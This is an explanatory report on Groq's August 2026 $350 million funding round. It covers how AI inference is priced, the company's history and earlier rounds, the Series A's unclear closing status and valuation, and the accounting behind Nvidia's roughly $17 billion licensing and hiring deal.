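# Groq's $350 million funding round of August 2026

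## What does Groq do, and what is AI inference?

Groq, based in Mountain View, California, runs AI models for other businesses for a fee. Customers reach its machines over the internet through a service called GroqCloud. In August 2026 the company reported having more than six million developers and 13 data centres across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, according to AI Engineer's *AI inference infrastructure*. That same month it announced a $350 million funding round, eight months after Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, licensed Groq's chip technology and hired most of its staff. Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2023.

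### Training, inference and tokens

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) plus instructions for calculating with them. GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, has about 120 billion parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The developer's computers run the model on a passage of text to predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, which for a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the numbers stay fixed once training ends.

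Inference means using a model after its training is finished. When somebody asks a question, computers run it through the model's fixed numbers to produce an answer one piece of text at a time. The model calculates which piece is most likely to come next, adds it to the answer, then repeats the whole calculation for the next piece.

Each of those pieces is a token, roughly a short word or part of a longer one. As a rule of thumb, a token is three-quarters of an English word. Inferse's *gpt-oss-20b*, for instance, equates 131,000 tokens with about 98,000 words. A 300-word answer therefore takes around 400 tokens, each requiring a round of calculation.

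Most AI training and inference runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU contains thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time. This suits AI because a model's arithmetic consists mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another's results. Forbes' *Supercharging AI* (2024) recounts how Nvidia came to dominate the market by adapting chips meant for video games to AI.

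Groq chose to build for inference only. The commercial theory, according to the early 2024 article *Blazing Inference Speed*, is that demand for training a given model tends to be fixed, while demand for running it can keep growing as more people use it. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), is designed to produce each token with as little delay as possible. It does this by keeping the model's data in memory on the chip, where the calculating circuits can reach it quickly.

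### What a customer pays

Companies that sell inference charge either by the token or for a GPU they keep ready for the customer, according to *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026). A customer who rents a GPU pays for it even when no requests arrive, whereas under per-token pricing the seller bears the cost of idle time. Sean treats owning a large cluster of chips as a separate business, since the owner may lease it to another company that sells the inference. Groq sells tokens and generates them on hardware it designed itself.

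The well-known models Groq offers were made by companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which have published the weights for others to download. Groq's *Supported Models*, the price list for GroqCloud, lists GPT OSS 120B at $0.15 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $0.60 per million tokens of output (what the model writes). CostBench's *All Groq Plans & Pricing* listed the same prices on 20 October 2026. Output costs four times as much, in good part because of the piece-by-piece writing described above. The machine can process all the tokens of a question together, but it cannot start on the tenth token of an answer until it has the ninth.

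Suppose a firm wants a 1,500-word report cut down to 300 words:

- The report is about 2,000 tokens of input, which at $0.15 per million costs $0.0003.
- The summary is about 400 tokens of output, which at $0.60 per million costs $0.00024.

The total is $0.00054, about a twentieth of a cent. Groq gives the model's speed as around 500 tokens a second, so the summary would take less than a second to write. The real bill would probably be somewhat higher, because GPT OSS 120B can generate reasoning text before its answer, and that text also counts as output. Selling inference by the token requires very large volumes, since at $0.00054 each, Groq would have to handle about 1.85 million requests to take in $1,000.

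Groq does not post prices for all its models. It once offered Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to any customer for $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens, according to an older price list, *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service*. Groq now reserves that model and the larger Llama 3.3 70B for enterprise customers, who negotiate a price with its sales staff.

### From selling chips to running a cloud

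Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016 with Douglas Wightman. Ross told Fortune (2024) that he left high school because he "was bored", took doctoral classes at New York University while still an undergraduate, and then dropped out of there too. At Google he worked on the tensor processing unit, or TPU, the chip that Google designed for its own machine learning. It began as a "20% project", under a policy that let engineers spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. Accounts differ somewhat on how much of the TPU was Ross's work. Groq credits him with designing and implementing the core elements of the first version, while press accounts mostly credit him with helping to invent it. Electronic Design's *Groq, Secretive Start-Up Rooted in Google, Hires Top Xilinx Executive* adds that Ross's name is on four of the underlying patents.

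Ross left Google in September 2016. Wightman came from Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, and was Groq's first chief executive. CNBC revealed the venture to the public in April 2017, and SiliconANGLE (2017) named the two as its principals. Deccan Chronicle's *Secret start-up working on next-gen chip* reported that Groq had by then hired eight of the first ten people on the TPU team.

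For several years, Groq planned to sell chips. It called its first design the Tensor Streaming Processor, and renamed it the LPU after ChatGPT made language models the obvious market. The chip was made with GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process, which was already old by 2024. Its most unusual feature, described in SemiAnalysis' *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, is that it has 230 megabytes of memory on board and no external memory. No useful language model fits into 230 megabytes, so Groq has to link many chips together to run one.

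By spring 2021, Groq had customers in data centres and self-driving vehicles, PE Insights reported, and Ross said there was more interest than the company could service. Groq had 122 employees at the end of 2020 and planned to have 250 by the end of 2021. It was also developing a second-generation chip. Wightman had already left, according to Electronic Design's *AI Chip Startup Led by Ex-Google Engineer Raises $300 Million*.

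Groq had only $3.4 million in sales in 2023, according to a Forbes figure cited in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Groq Raises $640 Million to Challenge Nvidia's AI Chip Dominance*. Forbes called the company "languishing" at the start of 2024.

Groq recovered by letting people try its chips without buying them. In February 2024 it opened GroqCloud to developers, and the service drew attention for its speed. *Blazing Inference Speed* reported that Groq was running Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral about ten times faster than other services, though it still described selling chips as Groq's main business. In March, according to AIM Research's *If You Care About AI Chips, You Should Know Groq's Breakthroughs*, Groq bought Definitive Intelligence, an analytics firm that had helped build the cloud service, and put the firm's co-founder Sunny Madra in charge of a new GroqCloud unit.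 When Meta released Llama 3 at noon on 18 April, Groq had it running for customers by midnight. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then measured Groq's speed at 877 tokens a second on the smaller Llama 3 model and 284 on the larger. Groq advertised these results as more than double those of any other provider.

Outsiders could easily check Groq's speed, but not its costs. Groq said that its chips did the work for a tenth of the price of conventional hardware, but customers see only what Groq charges. SemiAnalysis noticed that Groq was matching the cheapest sellers, at $0.27 per million tokens, and asked whether the chips made that price possible or whether Groq was subsidising it to create excitement. With $3.4 million in yearly sales and a new round to raise, Groq had a strong reason to subsidise the price, but that isn't evidence that it did.

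In March 2024 Groq had about 4,500 chips deployed, and Ross told Axios that there would be 1.5 million by the end of 2025 (*AI chip startup Groq grabs the spotlight*, 2024). AIM Research gives a target of just over 100,000 additional LPUs by the same date. That number covers only GroqCloud, not chips sold to others, but it is hard to believe that outside sales would have made up the difference.

In September 2025 Groq still offered clusters of LPUs for customers to install on their own premises, as Çıtak (2025) noted in *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation*. But by then it presented itself mainly as a supplier of inference, with data centres in North America, Europe and the Middle East, and more than two million developers using its services.

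### Who paid for it, up to September 2025

Designing chips costs a lot before it brings in any revenue, and Groq relied on investors' money throughout. The early backer was Chamath Palihapitiya, whose firm Social Capital put in $60 million through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares, according to Fortune (2024). Larger funds came in from 2021. The August 2024 round also brought in the investment arms of Cisco and Samsung, according to OODAloop's *AI Chip Startup Groq Gets $2.8 Billion Valuation in New Funding Round* (2024). Groq (2025) announced its largest round on 17 September 2025.

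| Date | Amount | Main investor | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | $10.3 million | Chamath Palihapitiya | Not reported | Electronic Design |
| 2017–2018 | $60 million (convertible note) | Social Capital | Not reported | Fortune |
| April 2021 | $300 million | Tiger Global and D1 Capital | $1.1 billion | Axios |
| 2023 | $50 million (advance on future shares) | Not reported | Not reported | SemiAnalysis |
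| August 2024 | $640 million | BlackRock funds | $2.8 billion | OODAloop |
| September 2025 | $750 million | Disruptive | $6.9 billion | Groq |

Groq received its first investment in 2016, as filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from October and December of that year show. Some accounts, including AIM Research's, wrongly date it to 2017.

Sources disagree more widely about the total. The sums in the table add up to about $1.8 billion, but Çıtak cites the data company PitchBook for more than $3 billion. In February 2025 Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia to expand its inference hardware, tied to a new data centre in Dammam. PitchBook may have counted that commitment as funding, which would explain most of the gap. If so, the lower figure is the better measure of what investors had put into the company, because the Saudi money was for building capacity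 and Groq did not present it as a purchase of shares.

Investors in 2024 valued Groq on its expected future sales. Its $2.8 billion valuation was more than 800 times the previous year's sales and 28 times the $100 million that Groq expected for 2024. Ross told Fortune that summer that Groq did not intend to live off venture capital. Thirteen months later, it raised another $750 million at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion, which includes the new cash. That valued Groq at $6.15 billion before the investment, and the new money bought roughly 11% of the company.

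Disruptive, which led the 2025 round, is a Dallas growth investment firm, meaning it buys stakes in private companies that are already expanding fast. Alex Davis founded and runs it. According to Groq's announcement, Disruptive's other large investments include Palantir, Airbnb, Spotify, Stripe and Databricks. By September 2025 Disruptive had put nearly $350 million into Groq, though Groq did not say how much of that was part of the 2025 round and how much came earlier. This money is separate from the $350 million that Groq raised from all the investors in its August 2026 round.

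## What did Groq announce on 17 August 2026?

Groq (2026) announced that it was raising $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, in a round it called a Series A. Disruptive led the round; a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms on which the other investors also buy. Groq also announced "planned participation" by Nvidia and said the round would bring its recent funding to $1 billion, including the $650 million it had raised in June. Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised Groq on both rounds, gave the same amounts and valuation.

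The announcement is short, and Groq left a good deal out of it:

| Term | What Groq announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $350 million | How much had arrived by 17 August |
| Valuation | $3.5 billion | Whether this includes the new money |
| Lead investor | Disruptive | How much Disruptive is putting in |
| Nvidia | "Planned participation" | The amount and the date |
| Other investors | No names | Whether there are any |
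| Use of the money | Clusters of Nvidia computers for customers | The split between equipment, buildings and running costs |
| Status | Subject to "customary closing conditions" | What the conditions are |

Groq said it wants to use the money to serve customers who need medium and larger clusters of Nvidia machines for both training and inference. This is a departure for Groq, which designed its own chips for inference alone. Deutscher (2026), in *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*, pointed out that even the Groq 3 LPU, the chip Nvidia developed from Groq's technology, can't train models. Groq will presumably use Nvidia's GPUs for training. Nvidia has already certified Groq as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which covers building and running Nvidia systems to Nvidia's designs. Groq expects to grow from 54 megawatts of capacity to more than 200 in 2027, but did not say how much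 of that growth the $350 million would pay for.

### Has the round closed, and has Nvidia paid?

The title of Groq's announcement begins "Groq Closes $350 million Series A", but Groq wrote near the end that the fundraise was still subject to closing conditions.

In a private funding round, investors first sign an agreement to buy shares at a stated price. They send the money and receive the shares at the closing, which can be the same day or months later. Before the closing, the company usually has to show that what it told the investors is still true and get any approvals it needs from its board, its shareholders or a regulator. If it can't, the investors may back out of the purchase. People in the industry also use "close" more loosely to mean that a company has found all the money it was looking for.

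The more natural reading of Groq's announcement is that by 17 August the investors had agreed to the deal but at least some of the money was still to come. Groq attached the conditions to the whole Series A, not just to Nvidia's part. A round can also have several closings, so Disruptive, the lead investor, could have paid by 17 August, with Nvidia to follow later on the same terms. That would reconcile the announcement's title with its text.

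Press reports differed on whether Nvidia had already invested. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* said it had, but Groq's own wording rules that out, at least as of 17 August. Verdict wrote that Nvidia was "expected to participate" and kept the caveat about closing conditions, while Deutscher took Groq to mean that Nvidia would join later. The most specific account, 东方财富网's Chinese newswire story *美国AI推理云独角兽Groq宣布完成3.5亿美元A轮融资 英伟达计划参投* (2026), said Nvidia had signed a statement of intent to invest but had not yet completed the investment. Groq's announcement doesn't mention a signed intent, so the newswire either had another source or was elaborating on the word "planned". Even if Nvidia did sign one, a statement of intent usually doesn't oblige the signer to invest.

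As of 6 December 2026, neither Groq nor Nvidia appears to have announced that the round has closed or that Nvidia has paid. Some later reports might give the impression that both happened. In November, 金融界's *AI新云板块动荡之际 英伟达(NVDA.US)支持的Groq寻求以80亿美元估值融资* (2026) called Groq a company backed by Nvidia, and EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026) said the Series A "brought in $350 million". Neither reported a payment by Nvidia, and EconoTimes took its figure from the August announcement.

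Private companies often don't announce that closing conditions have been met, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. Groq was approaching investors about a Series B by early November, which is indirect evidence that most of the round went through, because new investors would want to know who owns the company before agreeing on a price. Disruptive's part has therefore probably closed. This is much weaker evidence about Nvidia's part, which could be small enough to remain open without delaying anything else.

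### Why does a ten-year-old company call this a Series A?

The letters name classes of preferred shares, whose holders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. A startup's first big sale of preferred shares is normally its Series A, the next its Series B, and so on. Value the Markets' *Groq Secures $750 Million Funding, Doubling Valuation in One Year* labels Groq's August 2024 round Series D and its September 2025 round Series E, so the August 2026 round should have been Series F.

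The best explanation comes from a plan that Axios reported on 28 May 2026. According to Reuters' summary of that report, published in The Star as *Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (2026), Groq's shareholders would receive the last of the cash from the Nvidia deal and could then invest in "a new company", which the report called Groq 2.0. A later version of the Reuters story, carried by WDEZ, attributes the plan to Reuters' own source, which is some confirmation, although Axios and Reuters may have spoken to the same person. If the business is now in a new company, that company has no earlier series of shares, so its series letters start again at A.

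Groq's legal name changed at about the same time. It was still Groq Inc. in May, when it settled a trademark suit against Groq Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groq AI Hardware Firm Settles Trademark Suit Against Groq Health* (2026). It announced the June round as Groq, Inc. and the August round as Groq LLC. Unlike a corporation's shareholders, the owners of an LLC, or limited liability company, hold interests under a contract among themselves that largely sets their rights. An LLC can still issue its interests in lettered series, as a corporation does with preferred shares.

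There are two common ways to get from one form to the other:

- **Conversion:** Groq Inc. files papers to become an LLC. In general it remains the same legal person, with its contracts, debts and lawsuits.
- **Transfer:** the owners set up a separate LLC and move the business into it. Groq Inc. can then go on existing alongside it, holding whatever did not move.

The reported plan for a new company sounds more like a transfer, but a news report could also describe a converted company with new owners as "new". The difference matters to investors buying shares at a $3.5 billion valuation, because it affects whether their company is also answerable for claims over the Nvidia deal. Neither Groq nor Paul Hastings mentioned the change of form in August.

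Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* describes two former employees who sued in October as "former Groq Inc. stockholders", which suggests that their shares in the old corporation no longer exist or now belong to somebody else. 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, says they still own Groq shares. But it also reports their complaint that some shareholders were cashed out too cheaply, which fits Law360's description better.

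It is less clear which company received the $650 million from the June round. Under the plan reported in May, the money was to go into the new company, but Groq announced the round under the old corporation's name. Groq didn't give the round a letter in the August announcement either. So the Series A may be the new Groq's first lettered round but not its first money from investors.

An investor who bought shares in 2025, when Groq was valued at $6.9 billion, may not own any of the company valued at $3.5 billion. Under the reported plan, that investor received cash from the Nvidia deal and had to decide whether to reinvest some of it.

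### What share of the company did $350 million buy?

The answer depends on whether the $3.5 billion is post-money. If it is, the stake is:

$350 million ÷ $3.5 billion = 10%

If it is pre-money, meaning that it leaves out the new cash, the company is worth $3.85 billion once that cash arrives:

$350 million ÷ $3.85 billion = about 9.1%

Groq wrote that the fundraise "values the company at $3.5 billion", but did not say whether that included the new money. Bloomberg reported in August that Groq was worth $3.15 billion before the funding, and adding $350 million gives $3.5 billion, so the valuation is post-money. 东方财富网 also gives $3.5 billion as the post-money figure. The $350 million therefore bought a 10% stake. EconoTimes cites the Bloomberg figure but mistakenly presents "post-money" as Groq's own description of the August valuation. Groq had used that term in September 2025 for its $6.9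 billion valuation.

That 10% belongs to all the August investors together, and Groq has not disclosed how they divide it. At this price every $35 million buys 1% of the company, so Nvidia would own about 1.4% if it put in $50 million and 2.9% if it put in $100 million. (Both amounts are only illustrations.)

The calculation also assumes that Nvidia's money is part of the $350 million. Groq describes Nvidia as taking part in the round, which suggests that it is. If Nvidia instead put in $100 million on top, at the same price per share, the company would be worth $3.6 billion afterwards and the $350 million would have bought 9.7% of it.

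### Alex Davis's two roles

Groq's announcement quotes only Alex Davis, whom it identifies as executive chairman of Groq and chief executive of Disruptive. An executive chairman leads the board and helps run the company. Groq has a separate chief executive, co-founder Doug Wightman, who took the job after the Nvidia deal, according to The Next Web.

Davis therefore held senior positions at both Groq, which was selling a stake in itself, and Disruptive, which was buying. Groq's existing owners wanted a high price, while a buyer ordinarily wants a low one. When an investor with no previous stake leads a round, the price at least results from bargaining between parties who want different things. There is much less reason to assume such bargaining took place here.

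That doesn't mean the price was too low. Disruptive had backed Groq for years, and The Star reported that Disruptive and Infinitum, another existing investor, had agreed to cover any part of the June round that others didn't take. Disruptive probably owned a substantial part of the company before August, and an existing owner can gain from a high price. Disruptive would gain from a low price only if its share of the new money was larger than the share of the company it already owned.

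Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor owns 30% of Groq before the round:

| Share of the $350 million it supplies | Stake afterwards at $3.15 billion pre-money | Stake afterwards at half that price |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 28.0% | 26.4% |

An investor that already owns 30% of a company ends up with a larger stake at a low share price if it supplies more than 30% of a new round, and at a high price if it supplies less. At exactly 30%, the price makes no difference to its stake. Groq hasn't published Disruptive's existing stake or its share of the round, so it isn't possible to tell whether a high or low price would have left the firm with a larger stake.

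Investment firms have another reason to like a high price. They report the value of their holdings to their own backers, and they often value a private company based on its latest funding round. If Disruptive does this, a round it leads can raise the reported value of the shares it already owns.

Companies can deal with such conflicts by having directors who have no connection with the buyer negotiate and approve the deal. They can also offer every existing owner the chance to buy at the same price, so that a low price doesn't favour one of them. Groq may have done either, but it didn't mention doing so in August.

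Other investors could also have tested the price. In 2025, when Disruptive also led the round, Groq named BlackRock, Neuberger Berman and Deutsche Telekom Capital Partners among the investors. The June 2026 round was aimed at existing investors, according to PYMNTS's *Groq Seeks $650 Million Amid Shift to AI Inference Neocloud Business*, and in August Groq named only Disruptive and Nvidia. If Nvidia agreed to pay the same price, that would be some support for the valuation, though Nvidia also does business with Groq and might accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse. The $3.5 billion is best read as a valuation at which Groq's insiders were willing to invest, which is weaker evidence of the company's worth than a price set by an outsider.

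Davis is now seeking a much higher valuation from outside investors. 金融界 reported on 7 November that he wrote to investors in the autumn about a Series B at $8 billion before the new money. EconoTimes puts that at roughly 2.5 times the August valuation, using the $3.15 billion pre-money figure. For the August investors it is about 2.3 times, because the company was valued at $3.5 billion just after they paid. Their $350 million stake would be worth $800 million on paper at the new price. But $8 billion is only what Davis is asking, and it won't be strong evidence of Groq's value unless an investor without an existing stake agrees to it.

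## What did Nvidia buy from Groq in December 2025, and for how much?

Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired most of its employees, but did not buy the company. CNBC and Axios valued the deal at about $20 billion, but Nvidia's accounts show $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Most of the difference is probably Nvidia stock promised to the employees who moved, though neither company has confirmed that.

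### The terms

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and "other members of the Groq team" would join Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and GroqCloud would keep running. The announcement did not include the price or the number of staff leaving.

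Axios' *Scoop*, based on sources close to the deal, filled in some of this within days. About 90% of Groq's employees were said to be moving. Edwards had been Groq's chief financial officer. (Doug Wightman, who was chief executive at the time of the August round, came after him.)

Nvidia reported two months later, in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), that it had licensed Groq's "language processing unit technology", hired "certain Groq employees", and bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. The report covers the year to 25 January 2026.

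| | What Nvidia got | What Groq kept |
|---|---|---|
| LPU technology | A licence to use it | Ownership, and the right to use and license it |
| Staff | Ross, Madra and reportedly about 90% of employees | The remaining 10% or so |
| GroqCloud and its customers | Nothing | Everything |
| Existing products | Nothing | Everything |
| Shares in Groq | None | Not applicable |

Both companies explained the deal in general terms. Nvidia said in its quarterly results that the purpose was "to accelerate AI inference at global scale". Groq wrote that the companies shared an interest in making fast, cheap inference more widely available, and that Ross was joining Nvidia to "help advance and scale the licensed technology". That last phrase means that Nvidia intended to keep developing Groq's design with the people who had created it.

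### What can Groq still do with its technology?

Because the licence is non-exclusive, Groq can keep making, running and improving LPUs, and it can sell the same licence to Nvidia's competitors. It can't stop Nvidia from using the technology as long as Nvidia keeps to the contract. If Groq had sold its patents and designs outright, it would have needed Nvidia's permission to keep using them. An exclusive licence would have left Groq as the owner but barred other companies from using the technology, and such licences often bar the owner too.

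These rights are worth less than they sound, because turning a chip design into the next chip takes engineers. AMD, for example, could in principle pay Groq for the same licence, but it would get the designs without most of the people who know the reasons behind them.

A company normally owns what its employees invent at work, so Nvidia will own any improvements Ross's team develops there, unless the contract gives Groq a share in them. Neither company appears to have published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits how long the licence lasts or how Groq deals with Nvidia's rivals.

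The $17 billion price therefore seems more sensible for the team and the licence together than for the licence alone. Few companies would pay that much for a licence that the owner could also sell to a competitor the next day. If Nvidia had hired Ross and his engineers without a licence, they would have had to avoid Groq's patents and trade secrets, which would have ruled out much of what they knew how to do.

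### The price in Nvidia's accounts

According to a note in its annual accounts, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the deal closed and owed another $4 billion, including some "imputed interest", due within a year. The $13.0 billion is also a separate line in its cash flow statement.

Against this, Nvidia recorded two assets:

- $2.5 billion of developed technology
- $14.4 billion of goodwill

They add up to $16.9 billion rather than $17.0 billion because of imputed interest, which accountants assign to a delayed payment even if the contract doesn't mention any. A promise to pay $4 billion over the coming year is worth slightly less than $4 billion today, so Nvidia recorded the debt at about $3.9 billion and counts the rest as interest.

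Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer has put a value on everything it can list separately:

$16.9 billion − $2.5 billion = $14.4 billion

Accounting rules don't let a buyer list a trained workforce as a separate asset, so whatever Nvidia paid for the team had to go into goodwill. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology.

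Nvidia's accounts show that it paid mostly for something other than Groq's technology as it stood in December 2025. Nvidia valued that technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill, but these figures don't separate the value of the technology from the value of the people. The $2.5 billion is what the technology would cost to recreate, which can be far less than what it will earn. That cost is believable, since Axios counts about $3.3 billion of venture funding over Groq's whole life. The goodwill includes the value of future chips, which depend on both the existing technology and the people.

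The technology and the goodwill will also affect Nvidia's profits differently. Nvidia gives the technology a useful life of five years, so the expense will be roughly $500 million a year if Nvidia spreads it evenly. Nvidia records a loss on the goodwill only if it finds that the goodwill has lost value, which it checks at least once a year. The goodwill is also tax deductible, generally over 15 years under US law, which would save Nvidia about $200 million a year at the 21% federal rate.

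A company records goodwill when it accounts for a purchase as a business, but not when it buys a single asset such as a patent. Nvidia recorded goodwill, so for accounting purposes it treated a licence plus a team as a business, even though it bought no shares. This doesn't settle whether the deal should have gone through a merger review, because antitrust law has its own tests.

The deal was very large compared with Nvidia's earlier purchases. In January 2025, Nvidia had $5.2 billion of goodwill from all its past acquisitions, and the Groq deal added nearly three times as much. But Nvidia made $120 billion in profit in the year of the deal, so $17 billion was about seven weeks of profit.

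### How much has Nvidia paid?

Nvidia has paid about $16 billion of the $17 billion, and the last $1 billion is probably due at the end of December 2026. Its quarterly reports show the debt to Groq falling:

| Date | Still owed | Paid since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $3,921 million | $13,000 million, at closing |
| 26 April 2026 | $3,957 million | Nothing |
| 26 July 2026 | $986 million | $2,944 million, plus interest |

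The figure for April comes from Nvidia's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Imputed interest had added $36 million to the debt since January, a rate of about 3.7% a year. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it had paid Groq $2,944 million in the six months to 26 July. It must have paid all of this after 26 April, because the debt had not fallen before then.

Subtracting $2,944 million from $3,957 million leaves $1,013 million, but Nvidia reported owing only $986 million. Interest again explains the difference. If Nvidia paid Groq $3.0 billion around the start of July, about $56 million of that would be interest built up since December, which companies record in a different part of the cash flow statement. The other $2,944 million would be repayment of the original debt, which is the figure Nvidia reported.

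That would leave $1.0 billion to pay. Discounted at 3.7% a year, $1.0 billion due in late December was worth about $985 million on 26 July, within about $1 million of the reported debt. Nvidia hasn't published these round sums, but it is hard to see what else would fit so well, so the payments were most likely $13 billion at closing and $3 billion in the middle of 2026, with $1 billion left for the end of the year.

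Nvidia's next quarterly report, for the three months to 25 October, would have shown whether the company paid the last part early. But Nvidia missed the filing deadline after finding weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The delay came during an investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang's relationships and possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

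The same weaknesses give little reason to doubt the $17 billion figure. Nvidia has told investors not to rely on its January assessment of its controls (Open Magazine, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*, 2026), but it also said that it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts. The problems disclosed so far concern undeclared relationships and shipments of chips, not the Groq deal. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the January accounts, though not the two quarterly reports.

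### How did shareholders and staff get paid?

Nvidia bought no Groq shares, so it paid the company, which then had to pass the money on to shareholders. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays shareholders directly for their shares.

Axios reported how this was supposed to work. Most shareholders would receive a payment for each share, based on a value of $20 billion for the company. About 85% would come up front, 10% in the middle of 2026 and the rest at the end of the year. Someone who invested $10 million in September 2025, when Groq was valued at $6.9 billion, would get back about $29 million:

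- $24.6 million up front
- $2.9 million in mid-2026
- $1.4 million at the end of 2026

(This ignores any shares that Groq issued in between, and any special rights attached to particular shares.)

Employees were in a more complicated position, because startup staff usually earn their shares over several years. Shares that an employee has already earned are vested. The rest are unvested, and someone who resigns normally loses them. There is often a "cliff" as well, meaning that nothing vests until the employee has been there for a year. With about 90% of the staff leaving at once, ordinary rules would have wiped out a lot of unvested shares. Axios described a much more generous arrangement:

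| Employees | Vested shares | Unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most of those moving to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock, which vests over time |
| About 50 of those moving | Cash | Cash, without waiting |
| Those staying at Groq | Paid out | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |

Groq also removed the vesting cliff for employees who had been there less than a year, whether they were staying or leaving, so that they would get something up front.

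For example, an engineer moving to Nvidia might hold Groq shares worth $2 million at the $20 billion valuation, half of them vested. The engineer would get $1 million in cash, before tax and any cost of exercising share options. The other $1 million would come as Nvidia stock, which would rise or fall with Nvidia's share price, and the engineer would have to stay at Nvidia to collect all of it.

This arrangement gave most of the team a reason to join Nvidia and stay there. The 50 or so people who were paid entirely in cash had less reason to stay, unless Nvidia gave them new stock. Axios did not report who these people were or why they got better terms.

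Before the deal, Groq had never organised a way for employees or early investors to sell their shares. The deal gave many of them their first chance to get money for them, nine years after the company was founded.

### What explains the other $3 billion?

Axios's schedule lists what Groq's shareholders were to receive, while Nvidia's accounts record what Nvidia owed Groq. The two amounts should still be close, because most of the shareholders' money had to come from Nvidia.

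| When | Axios's percentages, applied to $20 billion | Nvidia's payments to Groq |
|---|---|---|
| At closing | $17 billion (85%) | $13.0 billion (76%) |
| Mid-2026 | $2 billion (10%) | About $3.0 billion (18%) |
| End of 2026 | $1 billion (5%) | About $1.0 billion (6%), not yet due |
| Total | $20 billion | $17.0 billion |

The last payments match, but the first payments differ by $4 billion, which is too much for rounding. Groq also could not have paid out $17 billion in cash when it had just received $13 billion.

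The Nvidia stock for unvested shares is the best available explanation for the gap between the two totals. When a buyer gives new employees stock that they must stay to earn, accounting rules generally treat it as pay for future work. The buyer records it as an expense over the years in which they earn it and leaves it out of the purchase price. But journalists' sources would naturally count it as part of what Nvidia was spending on Groq. If Nvidia promised about $3 billion of stock, both totals could be right.

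Nvidia's accounts don't show the $3 billion of stock separately, but the totals are large enough to include it. The company granted its employees stock awards worth $9.4 billion in the year to January 2026 and about $8 billion more in the following three months, based on the number of shares granted and their average value. The $3 billion could be in either figure or split between them.

Unvested shares alone would account for the $3 billion only if the staff moving to Nvidia held unvested shares equal to 15% of Groq. That would be high, since startups often set aside 10% to 20% of the company for all employee shares, vested and unvested. Nvidia may have added new stock awards to persuade people to come. It may also have paid separately for the early cash payouts to the 50 or so employees, and recorded those as a pay expense too.

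Nvidia may have paid less than $20 billion. A $20 billion valuation of all Groq's shares could include the $750 million Groq had raised three months earlier and the working cloud business it still owned. Axios reported the figure as "around $20 billion", which could be rounded from something like $19 billion.

Tax makes a full $20 billion payout even harder to explain. Groq was a corporation, and corporations normally owe tax on licensing income before they can distribute the rest. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion, minus any savings from Groq's past losses. Groq may therefore have had much less than $17 billion for its shareholders.

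Axios's percentages may have been right but applied to a smaller sum. The $13 billion Nvidia paid at closing is 85% of about $15.3 billion. If that was the total for shareholders, Groq would have had $1.7 billion of Nvidia's money left for taxes and its own business. This explanation rests only on arithmetic, and it would mean that shareholders received less than the $20 billion valuation suggested.

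How much they received is now in dispute in court. Axios ended its December account with "Everyone gets paid," but the former engineers who sued in October allege that the board withheld billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). The allegation is unproven. If the case goes ahead, Groq may have to disclose how much of Nvidia's money it distributed, and to whom.

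## What was left of Groq, and why was it valued at $3.5 billion?

After the Nvidia deal, Groq still had a working cloud service but few of the people who had designed its chips. It looked for a buyer for the service in January 2026, then raised $650 million in June to expand it. The $3.5 billion valuation in August includes that money and the $350 million raised in August, so investors valued the business itself at roughly $2.5 billion. As several press accounts pointed out, $3.5 billion was half of what Groq had been worth in 2025, but its shareholders had received billions of dollars in between.

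### What did Groq still have in January 2026?

In a March letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) said the deal would give the company "all of Groq's assets". Nvidia's annual report contradicts this, listing only a licence and employees. The senators' phrase resembles the first news of the deal, CNBC's 24 December report that Nvidia was buying Groq. CNBC's main source was Alex Davis of Disruptive, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025).

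Groq kept GroqCloud and its customers, the LPUs it already had running, ownership of its technology and about a tenth of its staff. It had raised $750 million in September 2025, but hasn't disclosed how much of that was left after the payouts to shareholders.

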